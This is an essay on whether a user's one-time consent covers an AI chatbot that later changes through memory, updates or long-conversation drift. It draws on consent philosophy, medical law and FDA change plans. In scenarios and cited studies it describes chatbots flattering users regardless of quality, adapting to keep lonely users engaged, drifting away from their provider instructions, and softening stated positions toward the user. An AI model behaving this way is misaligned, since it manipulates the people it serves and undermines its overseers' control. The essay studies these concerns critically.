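# Informed Consent and AI Systems That Adapt to Their Users

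## What informed consent is and when an AI user's consent is needed

Informed consent is permission that a person gives freely, with the capacity to decide and an adequate understanding of what they are permitting. It became central to medical ethics during the twentieth century, and rules on research and personal data also rely on it. Companies that run AI chatbots also ask users to agree to terms, usually once, when they open an account, but the system's behavior may change after that.

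A hypothetical user, Ruth, accepts a chatbot's terms in January because she wants help with job applications. By June the system brings up her father's illness, which she mentioned in March. It praises her drafts more than it used to, and when it disagrees with her it argues in the way that has persuaded her before. She has not clicked to accept anything since January. The timescale is realistic. According to the trade publication PPC Land, in *DuckDuckGo survey finds 56% of AI enthusiasts confide secrets to chatbots* (2026), OpenAI started showing advertisements to some ChatGPT users on 9 February 2026 and added data-sharing with advertisers to its privacy policy on 30 April, while promising to keep conversations private from advertisers.

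### What could have changed by June

A chatbot's weights are the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns text into a reply. They stay the same while Ruth types, but the context changes. The context is the text the chatbot reads before each reply: instructions, the conversation so far and any retrieved memories. As a conversation gets longer, the context grows, and the chatbot's behaviour can change, which is called drift, even though its weights stay the same.

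Memory is information about a user that the system stores after one conversation and uses in later ones. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all have it. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), a study of ChatGPT's memory, treats it as a means of personalisation, which is fitting replies to what the system knows or infers about a particular user. An update is a change made by the provider, the company that runs the system. It may replace the weights, or only rewrite the instructions or change how memory works. Any of these could explain what Ruth sees in June. A system that changes its behaviour towards a person in any of these ways is an adaptive system.

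### The structure and conditions of consent

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, consent has a definite shape: a person A consents to B's doing something to A, under a certain description. A man who lets a physician touch his testicles as part of a cancer exam has permitted the touching as part of that exam, and has not permitted it for the physician's amusement. Consent of this kind is permissive, meaning that it makes permissible an act that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. In Ruth's case A is Ruth and B is the provider, which decides how the system works and can answer for it. The hard part is the middle: what she lets the provider do, and under what description. (The set of acts that her consent permits is its scope.)

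Consent is valid when it releases the other party from a duty, and most accounts set four conditions for this. The person must have the capacity to decide, the other party must disclose certain information, and the person must understand at least some of it and choose voluntarily. A choice is not voluntary if it is coerced or, on many accounts, manipulated, which roughly means influenced in a way that bypasses or subverts the person's reasoning. More information cannot make an involuntary choice voluntary. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (2025), a paper on social robots, describes hidden influence that people mistake for their own motives, and concludes that a decision produced this way is not consent, however well informed the person is.

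How disclosure and understanding fit together is disputed. The philosopher Tom Dougherty's *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding* (2020) argues that whoever asks for consent has duties to put the other person in a good enough position to choose, and cannot rely on consent that results from breaching those duties. A physician who removes a prostate without mentioning sterility cannot rely on the signed consent of a patient who was unwilling to become sterile. These duties cover only what the asker can reasonably be expected to know. A researcher who gave radium enemas in 1900, unaware of the danger, did not breach them, but one who did so in 2000 without disclosing the danger would have.

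The same principle covers some failures of capacity. If a physician gives a patient a sedative that dulls concern about risk, and the patient therefore agrees to an operation, the agreement is invalid. A chatbot could do something similar by spending months putting a user at ease and then asking to store more information about her.

Consent requires less understanding than one might expect. Dougherty thinks that a person who receives terms of reasonable length and chooses not to read them takes responsibility for her own ignorance of at least some facts. Someone can even consent to a surprise, plausibly because she has a rough class of surprises in mind. If the surprise is a punch, she can fairly complain that she never agreed to that. But Dougherty also holds that consent fails when the person was in too poor a position to give it, even if the other party could not have done more to help.

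### How much the asker must disclose

Medical law has used three standards for what a doctor must tell a patient. The professional standard requires what doctors customarily disclose. The reasonable person standard requires whatever a reasonable patient would find relevant. The individual standard requires whatever the particular patient would find relevant, given her own idea of a good life, even if that idea is unusual.

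In *Canterbury v Spence* (1972), a US appeals court refused to let medical custom determine what doctors must tell patients. It doubted that any real custom existed and worried that courts would mistake the lack of one for a custom of silence. It also reasoned that leaving disclosure to doctors would give them a decision that belonged to the patient. But the court rejected a test based solely on what the individual patient considers important, because a physician could hardly know that. It instead asked what a reasonable person would consider important in what the physician knows or should know to be the patient's position.

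In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court went further. It held that a risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to attach significance to it, or if the doctor is or should be aware that this particular patient would. Mrs Montgomery, who was diabetic, faced a risk of around 9 to 10% that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during delivery. Her doctor's policy was not to mention this risk, because women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean. The court took the doctor's awareness of how patients would react as further proof that she should have disclosed it. It also held that a doctor does not fulfil the duty to inform by overwhelming a patient with technical information or routinely demanding a signature on a form.

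On this view, a material fact is one that could reasonably change a person's decision to consent. A chatbot's intent to persuade is a good candidate. In the experiment behind *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), telling people about this intent made the chatbot less persuasive. The result doesn't show whether they would have declined the conversation, but many people would want to know beforehand about a fact that changes how they take what they hear.

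The professional standard is the least suited of the three to AI, because providers would be defining their own duty with little settled custom to base it on. The individual standard is more workable than it was in 1972, when the court objected that a doctor can't know what a patient cares about. A provider with months of Ruth's conversations often could know what she cares about, but it would have to mine those conversations to find out, and she may not have permitted that.

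### What consent is for

How demanding consent requirements should be depends on why they exist. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses seven rationales, all of which have problems, and five apply directly to Ruth.

The simplest reason to require consent is that it protects people. They tend to know what is good for them, and to care about it, more than a professional does, so asking them keeps them from harm. If this were the only reason, a provider that could show its adaptations were good for users would have little need to ask. But protection can't explain why most people think a doctor must respect a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a transfusion, even when the patient may die without it.

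Autonomy, the most influential rationale since the 1970s, does better there. On this view, a person should be able to act on a plan she chose herself, so even a beneficial change in the chatbot counts against the provider if it makes a decision for her. But this rationale has trouble explaining why a surgeon who experiments on a patient under anaesthesia gravely wrongs her, since she is performing no action for the surgeon to block. A user is similarly unaware of much of what a provider does with her data.

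Some philosophers see consent mainly as protection against abuses such as deceit, coercion and exploitation. On this view, an honest provider with plain terms has done most of what it owes. The view doesn't account for why a doctor who has explained everything honestly should try again after finding that the patient still misunderstands a serious risk. Other philosophers argue that consent protects trust, because people who learn of violations become less willing to go to doctors and hospitals. Taken alone, that rationale suggests that a violation nobody can detect is harmless, which is a troubling result when a company can alter software without its users noticing.

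Non-domination is the idea that nobody should live under another's arbitrary control. It helps explain why research participants may leave a study at any time, and it is most relevant to a provider that can change the system at will, even one that never misuses that power. The usual objection is that closely monitoring doctors would stop their power from being arbitrary, yet patients would still have to consent. For chatbots, the objection may suggest a useful safeguard, since outside supervision could provide some of the protection that consent does.

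### What Ruth's consent would permit

Most of what the chatbot says to Ruth doesn't need her permission. Answering her question or arguing a point doesn't wrong her, even if she changes her mind. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* offers a reason for this, which is that people have a right to form their attitudes in the light of reasons, and argument respects that right while subliminal messaging violates it. The paper also objects to advertising and nudges that give no reasons, a standard so strict that even a friend's cheerful tone of voice begins to seem suspect. But the paper seems right about ordinary conversation.

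Hospitals don't run a formal consent procedure for minor interventions either, such as a standard blood draw. The need for robust consent grows with an intervention's risk and impact, with how private and value-laden it is, and with the practitioner's conflicts of interest and lack of supervision. By these criteria, four things a provider might do to Ruth plausibly need her consent.

The need for consent is clearest when an AI system stores or infers personal facts about its user. In DuckDuckGo's *Survey* (2026), 32% of AI users said they had confided something to a chatbot that they kept from people they would normally trust, such as a parent, a close friend or their doctor, though DuckDuckGo sells privacy products and so has an interest in the number. Lichelle Wolmarans and Alex Voorhoeve, in *What Makes Personal Data Processing by Social Networking Services Permissible?* (2022), describe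 the interests at stake in such data as control over how one appears to others, the intimacy that comes from telling only some people, and protection from discrimination and higher prices. Personal facts are harder to control when a system can infer them. Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, recall how the retailer Target identified pregnant customers from purchases such as vitamins and unscented products, and how one father complained about the baby advertisements sent to his teenage daughter before learning that she was pregnant. Chats can also be used to train models. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025), which analysed 28 documents from six chatbot developers, concluded that the companies train on users' conversations unless they explicitly say otherwise.

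Under research ethics, experiments require more consent than ordinary care does, even when the procedure is equally intrusive, but there are exceptions. US rules let review boards waive consent for many studies of no more than minimal risk, and comparing two widely used drugs may be acceptable without the full consent process. A provider could surely test two button layouts on Ruth under similar exceptions, but it would need consent to test whether a warmer manner keeps lonely users talking longer.

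Consent is also needed for influence that would otherwise be wrongful. In *Protecting Minds* (2026), Thomas Douglas defends a right against interference with the mind, modelled on the right against interference with the body. It protects people from some actions that change their mental states through processes that don't respond to the reasons for or against the change. Brain interventions are the obvious example, but Douglas also includes loot boxes, the chance-based rewards in computer games that condition players to keep playing. In a short piece about the book, *Thomas Douglas's "Protecting Minds"* (2026), he suggests that the wrong may grow with the importance of the mental state affected. Praise that follows the quality of Ruth's drafts gives her a reason to think well of them, but praise given whatever she writes, because it brings her back, is closer to a loot box. Consent can make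 a difference to such cases, since someone might ask a chatbot to badger them into going to the gym.

Chatbots may be able to adapt to their users more than social media feeds can. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that a generative system can change the response itself, for example by restating an argument to suit the user's last message, whereas a feed mostly chooses among existing items. The paper presents this as a hypothesis about design and does not measure the effect.

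Of the four, being led into emotional reliance has the weakest case for requiring consent, because people come to depend on friends all the time without anyone asking permission. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes a gradual process in which small acts of delegation add up to a transfer of agency, though from outside the process looks like consent because the user keeps choosing it. Consent seems to be needed when a provider leads Ruth into reliance by designing for attachment and profiting from it, which a friend doesn't do.

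### What clicking "I agree" settles

Ruth did click a button. Chomanski and Lauwaert write in *Online Consent* that a consumer gives online consent when she indicates by some action that she agrees to the terms of a product or service. They defend this consent as valid, with caveats, by appealing to a right not to know. Pistilli and Trevelin are less convinced, because they think consent carries a moral weight that clicking alone does not supply.

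The evidence suggests that many people don't understand what they are agreeing to. *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) reports interviews with 21 people who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support, 13 of whom never read privacy policies. The sample is small, but these users had more to lose than most. Studies cited by Wolmarans and Voorhoeve found that most internet users wrongly believe a website with a privacy policy cannot share their data without permission. People also give too little weight to what they give up when a service is free, and companies have reason to exploit this. Wolmarans and Voorhoeve think that when exchanging data for a service is permissible, it is because the exchange gives people sufficiently valuable options. They don't conclude that users need better consent buttons, since their view puts the burden on whoever designs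 and regulates the options.

Still, the argument that clicking "agree" gives consent has some merit. If the terms were short and clear and Ruth skipped them, she can't complain that nobody told her what they contained. But this defends the provider only for acts the terms describe. A clause about "personalising your experience" covers remembering her preferences, but it is too vague to cover flattering her.

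The dispute is partly about whether agreeing to use a chatbot is more like making an ordinary purchase or consenting to medical care. In most commerce, the law doesn't require sellers to disclose everything relevant or check that buyers understand it, and someone who buys a car generally can't undo the sale by changing their mind. Patients are owed more, and they can withdraw after agreeing, which suggests that medical consent is meant to give them control over time. A chatbot subscription is sold much like a car, but the inferences, experiments and cultivated attachment affect Ruth herself and continue after the sale. A click that is sufficient consent for the subscription may therefore not be sufficient for those practices.

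## Whether consent assumes a counterparty that stays the same

In January, Ruth agreed to use a chatbot that behaves differently in June. A simple argument concludes that her agreement doesn't cover what it does now:

1. Consent permits only acts that fit the description a person agreed to.
2. That description must be settled, and the person must understand it, when she consents.
3. No description available at the start settles how an adaptive system will later behave.

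If all of this is true, the first consent can't cover the system's later behaviour. This assumes that a person can consent only to a fixed counterparty, one whose future conduct is settled enough to describe. Pistilli and Trevelin make a similar assumption when they write that consent developed in settings with fairly stable boundaries and predictable outcomes, such as a known medical procedure performed by identifiable practitioners.

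As it stands, the argument would also rule out consent in ordinary cases. People consent to surgery and take in lodgers all the time, though no description settles what a surgeon will do on finding something unexpected or what a lodger will cook. So at least one premise needs weakening, and the question is how much of the conclusion would still follow.

### What one "yes" permits

Manson explains in *The Scope of Consent* that a person consents to a type of act, so the description they agree to can leave many details of the particular act open. Someone who lends a camera doesn't know what pictures the borrower will take. Manson compares this to asking a shopkeeper for five red apples, where any five red ones will do but green ones won't. Consent is "open-but-bounded" in the same way.

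Not every unknown detail matters to consent. A patient who agrees to a blood test needn't know that the syringe comes from Scotland, because nobody needs permission to use Scottish things, whereas a nurse does need permission to puncture the patient's skin. By this test, a chatbot can start giving shorter answers without exceeding what Ruth permitted, but it needs separate permission to start inferring facts about her health. Manson accepts that a person can make a trivial fact matter by saying so. If a patient with a phobia of Scottish objects tells the nurse about it, the nurse may not use that syringe.

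It is harder to tell how long consent lasts. Manson imagines someone who agrees to a kiss, but the other person leaves the room and returns for it after a bike ride, a week's holiday or twenty years. We know from shared background knowledge that the permission has lapsed by twenty years, though perhaps not exactly when it lapsed. A provider can't rely on such knowledge when someone consents by clicking on a sign-up page, because people share little understanding of how long that consent lasts.

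Philosophers also disagree about what determines the scope of consent. Dougherty's book, also called *The Scope of Consent*, compares three accounts, which Woodard summarizes in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent*. Suppose that in January Ruth accepted a term letting the provider remember what she says "to make replies more helpful". In June she is considering a job in another city, and the chatbot mentions her father's illness as a reason to stay. Did she permit that use of what she told it?

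If scope depends on *permissive intention*, Ruth permitted it only if she intended to release the provider from its duty not to do it. The remark is in scope if she meant "remember whatever I tell you", but not if she meant "remember my work history". The provider can't tell which she meant, and Ruth may not know either, since people rarely form such precise intentions while opening an account. Dougherty objects that public meaning takes priority over private intention when the two conflict. Woodard gives the example of a host who says "please bring your dog" while picturing a golden retriever, and who has also permitted the guest to bring a Labrador.

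*Successful communication* also requires the provider to correctly interpret Ruth as intending to permit the act. This requirement suits conversations better than clicks, because the provider receives the same click from everyone and nobody at the company considers what Ruth in particular meant. At most, the provider can take her to mean what users generally mean when they accept that sentence. Users probably don't have in mind a remark about a sick parent during a conversation about a job.

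Dougherty's own account is the *due diligence* principle. An act is in scope if there is enough evidence that Ruth intended her click to cover it. This includes both the evidence the provider has and the evidence it has a duty to gather. How much is enough depends partly on how bad a misunderstanding would be. If Ruth has often asked the chatbot to weigh her father's care against job offers, the remark is plausibly in scope. If she mentioned his diagnosis once, late at night, the provider should have the chatbot ask her first, since asking would take almost no effort.

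None of these accounts requires Ruth to foresee the particular remark. Due diligence is the most favorable to adaptive systems, because an act that nobody described in January can fall within the January consent if the evidence in June is good enough. But Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, points out the strange result that the scope of consent can grow while the person who gave it does nothing, because the principle applies at a particular time. Suppose a patient agrees to a procedure in faltering English. A biopsy is outside the consent while the doctor is unsure what the patient meant, but falls within it once the doctor has learned more about how the patient speaks.

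This is merely odd with one patient, but a provider could expand what Ruth has permitted by analysing her conversations more closely, and she may not have permitted that analysis either. Ichikawa prefers to separate whether someone consented from whether the other party took enough care to find out. That seems better for adaptive systems, since it keeps the limits Ruth set and still faults a provider that doesn't check them.

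Woodard has other worries. Dougherty holds that nobody can consent by accident, but also that the scope of consent isn't under the giver's control, and Woodard sees no good explanation for the mismatch. Dougherty also supports the principle by asking what the person who received consent could say to justify their behaviour to the person who gave it. Woodard finds this test too coarse, because someone who oversteps can often reply that the other person should have disclosed her unusual preferences. (Providers would surely say this.)

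Her last worry is that the principle gives little guidance. Applying it requires judging conventions, personal history, stakes and what each side must reasonably accept, and the two sides will probably disagree. A doctor might manage this for one patient, but a chatbot company would have to automate the judgement for millions of people, with few settled conventions and a commercial interest in the answer.

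Ruth might try to protect herself by attaching conditions to her consent. *Conditional Consent* (Chadha, 2021) distinguishes two ways to do this. Ruth could restrict the scope of her consent, so that the provider may remember what she says but not use it for advertising. Or she could make whether she consents at all depend on a condition. In Chadha's example, Aliyah tells Beau that she consents to his entering her apartment on Friday if he visits his mother on Wednesday. If he doesn't visit his mother, Aliyah hasn't consented to anything.

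The difference matters when a service changes. If Ruth restricted the scope of her consent, a provider that uses her memories for advertising wrongs her, but it may keep storing them. If she consented on condition that the service would never carry advertisements, the first advertisement would mean that she never permitted any of it, including the storage since January. Chadha accepts retroactive results like this. He argues that if someone consents to sex on condition of payment afterwards, and the other person leaves without paying, there was no valid consent. He also thinks that a person who breaks a condition without noticing still acts without consent, though perhaps not culpably. A provider could be in that position if it hasn't noticed a change in its model.

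A sign-up page gives Ruth nowhere to state a condition. Manson thinks a take-it-or-leave-it offer can be appropriate, for instance when a blood donor makes an unworkable demand and the researcher has plenty of other donors. He also describes a view on which an unspoken restriction doesn't count if the person could easily have voiced it. By the same reasoning, we can infer little from Ruth's silence, because she had no way to voice a restriction.

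### How much she had to understand

The argument also requires Ruth to understand a settled description. Danielle Bromwich and Joseph Millum think valid consent requires much less understanding. In *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* (2018), they argue that a person must understand that she is giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what she is consenting to. Understanding what she is consenting to requires only that both parties share an understanding of how the rights between them will change.

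Their test case is Vincent, who agrees to let a doctor insert a needle into his arm for a muscle biopsy. He pictures an ordinary syringe, but the doctor uses a much bigger needle, which he would have refused. What he permitted depends on what each of them took "needle" to mean in that setting. If Vincent took it to mean any medical needle, he permitted the big one, even if it surprised him. If he took it to mean an ordinary syringe and the doctor meant medical needles in general, he permitted only the syringe. But if the doctor instead meant the big needle specifically, they failed to communicate and Vincent permitted nothing.

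By the same test, a vague word like "personalise" may cover only remembering Ruth's preferences, if that is all she took it to mean. If the provider meant something specific that she would never have guessed, such as fitting arguments to her weak points, she permitted nothing.

Bromwich and Millum also have a reply to the worry that nobody can describe the later behaviour. Like Dougherty, they distinguish a risk that a researcher couldn't have known about from one that she knew about and withheld. In their view, only withholding invalidates consent. The participant understands the same things in both cases, so a lack of understanding can't explain the difference. They argue that a researcher who withholds a risk takes illegitimate control of the decision.

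In *Disclosure and Consent to Medical Research Participation*, Bromwich and Millum (2013) call this a form of fraud. Their example is a 1963 experiment at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn, where researchers injected live cancer cells into 22 chronically ill patients. The researchers didn't mention cancer because they considered it immaterial and thought the word would cause needless anxiety.

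If this is right, unpredictability alone doesn't invalidate consent to an adaptive system. If a provider tells Ruth that its chatbot will change in ways the provider can't fully predict, it has told her the truth, and she can accept the uncertainty. But a provider that knows its chatbot tends to become more flattering with long use, and says only that it may change, resembles the researcher who kept quiet.

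This creates an awkward incentive for companies to stay ignorant by not testing. But negligent ignorance is no excuse, and researchers have already documented drift in long conversations, so a provider that never tested for it would have a poor defence.

The account requires little, but online consent may still not meet its conditions. Vincent knows that a doctor needs his permission to put a needle in his arm, but someone who clicks through a sign-up page to reach the chatbot may not realise that she is giving up a right. If she doesn't, she fails to meet even the condition that she understands she is consenting.

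### Consenting to someone's judgement, or to a rule

In many medical practices, people consent before anyone knows exactly what will happen. A surgeon can't consult an anaesthetised patient, so surgical consent commonly leaves the surgeon some discretion to deal with what the operation reveals. A psychotherapy client agrees that the therapist will respond to whatever comes up, which neither can predict months ahead, and hopes to be changed by the process. In both cases the person accepts someone else's judgement, exercised for a known purpose and within professional limits.

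Consent to research can be broad or specific. Biobanks store human samples and reuse them in studies that nobody has thought of yet. Manson sees no difficulty in consenting to this, because a participant can permit research uses in general without permitting the sale of her data or its disclosure to the police or insurers. But he notes that the doctrine of *informed* consent requires a lot of specific information about specific acts, and he leaves open what its scope would be.

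Participants in an adaptive clinical trial consent to rules for changing the trial as results come in. The researchers may drop a treatment or assign more people to another, but they write the rules before the trial begins. Participants don't know which treatment they will get, but they can find out how the researchers will decide.

Medical devices that keep learning are the closest comparison to Ruth's chatbot. Hatherley and Sparrow (2022), in *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, contrast them with "locked" devices, which stop learning before clinics start using them. A learning device can change over time, and copies of it in different hospitals can become different from each other. A patient who returns for a second treatment, or moves to another hospital, may therefore face different risks from the same product. Hatherley and Sparrow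 conclude that standard information may not be enough for informed consent, and that manufacturers may not always be able to describe the risks of a particular version.

They limit this conclusion to devices that help deliver treatment, such as surgical robots. Doctors don't normally tell patients which tools informed their advice, so a learning system that only advises the doctor probably raises no new consent problem. Ruth uses her chatbot without a doctor to catch its mistakes, so it is closer to the surgical robot.

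Regulators have faced a similar problem with medical devices that change after review. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged. A manufacturer generally has to apply again to make a significant change. To avoid repeated applications, it can now submit a predetermined change control plan along with the device. Under the FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended changes, how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and their effects.

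FDA staff illustrated this in a webinar on an earlier version of the guidance, FDA's *Final Guidance* (2025), using examples such as a hypothetical imaging system that highlights possible cancers. Its plan lets the manufacturer retrain the system to work faster, as long as its sensitivity and specificity (how well it detects cancers and avoids false alarms) stay above a set level. The manufacturer needs no new application for a version that is 20% faster and equally accurate, but does need one for a version used with a different dose of the accompanying drug, because the plan doesn't mention doses. For automatic updates, the staff suggested "guardrails" that define how far the device may change.

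Together these practices suggest a weaker and more plausible version of the second premise, in which the parties need to settle only the limits on later conduct at the start. Those limits define the *agreed range*, within which a person has accepted that the system's behaviour may vary. The third premise then has to change too, because somebody may be able to describe in January what a chatbot won't do by June, even though nobody can describe everything it will do. For example, a provider could promise that the chatbot will never use health information to sell things, and that its praise will continue to depend on the quality of the work.

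The analogy with devices has limits. The FDA, rather than the patient, examines the plan and can reject it, while Ruth has only the provider's word. It is also easier to set a minimum accuracy for detecting cancer than a maximum for flattery.

There isn't much experience to learn from. Healthcare Dive reported that as of November 2024 the FDA had authorised change plans, but no device that keeps adapting in use. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reported that most makers of AI devices don't use these plans. China's regulator, by contrast, keeps the counterparty fixed by requiring manufacturers to lock their algorithms so that the same input always gives the same result, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*.

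### The objection that people change too

Even requiring chatbots to stay within an agreed range may seem to hold them to a stricter standard than people. Ruth's friends learn what persuades her. Her doctor picks up new habits and has bad days, and nobody thinks Ruth should sign a new consent form each time. Hatherley and Sparrow similarly concede that medical tools and treatments have always changed, and that doctors have kept up through further training. They think learning devices differ mainly because they may change faster than doctors can adapt.

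The objection defeats the argument in its original form. If consent required an unchanging counterparty, nobody could consent to anything involving another person. But chatbots may still differ from people in ways that affect how wide a range of changes a user can agree to.

One possible difference is that Ruth can see a change more easily in a friend than in a chatbot. She would probably notice if a friend became distant or started flattering her, and she could ask why. A chatbot may look exactly the same the day after an update. She may also be unaware of much of what it stores about her, since *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* found that ChatGPT had more control than its users over what went into its memory. But people can hide their changes too, and the difference depends on what providers choose to do, since they could publish a record of every update.

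Answerability is a harder problem. When Ruth's friend changes, that friend is also the one who owes her an explanation. A chatbot can generate an explanation, but the provider controls how the chatbot changes. In *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, Lange (2026) uses this split to argue that AI companionship lacks the structure of a personal relationship. The provider can answer for the chatbot but may decline to. *The Governance of Intimacy* (2026), a study of romantic AI platforms' policies, found that the policies shift responsibility for risks such as false outputs onto users.

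An update that reaches millions of people can do more harm than one doctor's bad habit, but its scale probably doesn't make Ruth's own consent any weaker. A change that affects everyone may be easier to catch, because users can compare their experiences. Personalisation reduces that advantage. Copies of a learning device can diverge between hospitals, and Ruth's chatbot may likewise behave differently from her sister's, so neither sister can learn much from the other's experience.

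The most important difference is that somebody may be optimising the changes for a goal that isn't Ruth's. In Stanford Law School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta's AI Chatbot Policies*, one contributor warns that companion providers have an incentive to make their products addictive if they earn more when people stay longer. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin counted 276 dark patterns (manipulative design features) in five popular companion apps. The count doesn't show how much these features affected users, and a general-purpose chatbot may be less manipulative.

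Salespeople also adapt to customers for someone else's benefit, but customers generally know they are dealing with a salesperson. A chatbot that offers help with job applications seems to adapt for the user's benefit. People can accept a surgeon's discretion without knowing how the surgeon will use it because they know what it is for. If Ruth accepted adaptation to get better help, and the provider adapts the system to keep her talking, the provider is using discretion she never gave it, even if each reply seems harmless.

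### Three kinds of change

A provider's obligations to Ruth after a change depend on what has changed. If the system's behaviour has changed within the agreed range, her original consent still covers it. She may dislike the result and leave, but she can't complain that the change was made without her permission.

But small changes within the range can add up. If a provider compares each version only with the one before, it may never find a significant change, even though the chatbot in June is very different from the one in January. FDA staff recommend comparing each modified version of a device with the original and considering the combined effect of all the changes. Chatbot providers could sensibly do the same.

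A change to the range itself is material, so it requires renewed consent from Ruth. For example, if she accepted memory only as a way to get better answers, using her stored memories for advertising would require asking her again. Similarly, the FDA generally requires a manufacturer that wants to alter its change plan to submit the altered plan for review.

Manson's biobank participant can consent broadly because "research" excludes some uses. Many companies' terms reserve the right to change the terms later, but a clause that permits any change excludes nothing, so a provider can't cite it to show that every future change falls within the range a user consented to.

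The third kind of change is in Ruth. People's preferences shift all the time, but their permissions normally last until they withdraw them. The due diligence principle reflects this by counting earlier consent that the person hasn't revoked. That is reasonable when the person can notice what is happening and object.

It is less reasonable if the chatbot has made Ruth less likely to object, and worse still if the provider then cites her contentment in June as evidence of what she meant to permit in January. Changing someone can be part of what they agreed to, as in psychotherapy, but a therapy client has asked for the change, whereas Ruth asked for help with job applications.

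### Whether the problems of training data carry over

Pistilli and Trevelin identify three problems that they think undermine consent to AI. They wrote about people whose data trains a model and who may never use that model, so their arguments apply only partly to Ruth.

Their *scope problem* is that nobody can foresee everything a model might generate from a person's data. They imagine a voice actor who provides recordings for audiobooks, and a model that could then produce hate speech or political endorsements in the same voice. But permission for audiobooks already excludes political endorsements. The example shows that a boundary may be hard to enforce, which is different from being unable to draw one. Ruth is better placed than the actor in one respect, because she sees the replies she gets, though she doesn't see the inferences behind them.

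The *temporality problem* is that consent happens at one moment while its effects continue indefinitely. Developers can't easily remove the influence of someone's data from a trained model, the model may continue to develop, and its outputs may be used to train others. Pistilli and Trevelin call the weakening link between the original permission and later uses "consent decay". Removal would be difficult for Ruth mainly if the provider trains on her conversations, since stored memories are easier to delete, but the model's continued development affects her directly.

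"Decay" may be the wrong word, though, because Ruth's January permission can remain as strong as ever for the acts it covers while the provider does more and more that it doesn't cover. If that is the problem, the provider should ask her before it does anything outside the permission, whether that is after two weeks or three years. Asking her again every year would be the natural remedy if consent weakened with age.

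Finally, the *autonomy trap* is that agreeing now can restrict a person's choices later. One of Pistilli and Trevelin's examples is a lending algorithm trained on people's financial histories, which may then limit their access to credit. They call this paradoxical, but people often choose to limit their later options, for instance by taking out a mortgage. Their better objection is that people can't fully appreciate beforehand what they are giving up. Ruth's case may be worse than the borrower's. A lender's refusal leaves the borrower's judgement intact, so the borrower can still resent it and complain. A chatbot that gradually changes what Ruth wants may affect the judgement she needs to decide whether to keep using it.

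## Behaviour that shifts within a conversation

A long conversation may be enough to take a chatbot outside the range of behaviour Ruth agreed to, even if its weights haven't been updated and it has stored nothing about her. Suppose she starts a conversation to rework a cover letter, and eighty messages later she is writing about her father's illness. By then the chatbot may be warmer, less willing to disagree or less careful than when she started.

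### How fixed weights give different replies

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To choose each token, it runs the whole context through its weights, starting with the provider's instructions, known as the system prompt. At message 80, the model performs the same kind of calculation as at message 1, but on a much longer text that is mostly the conversation.

The instructions become a smaller part of this text as the conversation grows. If they take up 200 tokens and Ruth's first message takes up 50, the instructions are 80% of the context. After 80 messages averaging 300 tokens each, they are less than 1%. This matters because the model uses a step called attention to weigh the tokens it has already read. Each attention calculation gives every token a weight, and the weights must add up to 1, so a longer conversation spreads the same total over more tokens.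 If the weights were even, the instructions' share of the total would equal their share of the context.

Language models don't spread their attention evenly across the text. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) tracked the share of attention that one part of a small Llama model gave to its instructions over 12 conversations. The share stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns. In their simplified mathematical account, a model's own words stay within a narrow region of its internal space, while another speaker's words can widen that region and, with it, the range of possible replies.

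Li and colleagues gave an early demonstration that a chatbot's behaviour drifts within a conversation. They had two copies of a chatbot talk for eight rounds, each with its own instruction, such as always replying in French. At each round they put a test question to one copy and used a short program to score whether the answer still followed its instruction. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B followed its own instruction less as the rounds went on and gradually took up its partner's. A plausible cause is that the model's attention to its instruction fades. Boosting that attention made the model follow the instruction better, but the researchers present the link as a hypothesis.

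A chatbot's own earlier replies can also make its later answers less accurate. In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini 48 maths problems, each split across several turns. The model solved 43 of them when its context held only the user's messages, but 33 when the context also held its own replies. An early mistake stays in the context, and later replies may build on it. However, removing the replies also shortens the context, which could explain some of the difference.

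How far a model drifts depends partly on its training. *DIAL* (2026), which presents a way to adjust how strongly a model follows an instruction, compared two versions of its method over ten turns. The ordinary version's score fell to 0.75 by the tenth turn, while the score of the version trained on examples that included earlier, unrelated conversation stayed between 1.33 and 1.49. So when Ruth's chatbot drifts, some of the drift results from the provider's choices.

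### How much behaviour shifts

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, tested whether a conversation can change the opinions a model states. They asked a model to choose between two opposing answers, had it debate the topic for ten rounds with a model from another family, and then asked the original question again. They ran 30 moral dilemmas and 30 safety queries three times each. OpenAI's GPT-5 changed its answer 54.7% of the time, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 changed its answer 24.9% of the time. When GPT-5 could instead answer on a scale from 0 to 100, its position moved by 29.2 points on average.

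These figures come from hard conditions, since the other model was trying to persuade and the researchers had chosen safety queries that one model answered and the other refused. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers on political questions after reading long texts, but only 1.7% after doing its own research. Not every change is a fault, since a chatbot that never changed its answer after ten rounds of good argument would be a poor adviser. But if Ruth asks the same question in two conversations, she may get opposite answers without knowing that the earlier messages caused the difference.

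*Model vs. User* (2026) tracked the values that models expressed over several turns and found that a value expressed strongly in the first reply tended to soften towards the user's side, even when the researchers weren't steering the model.

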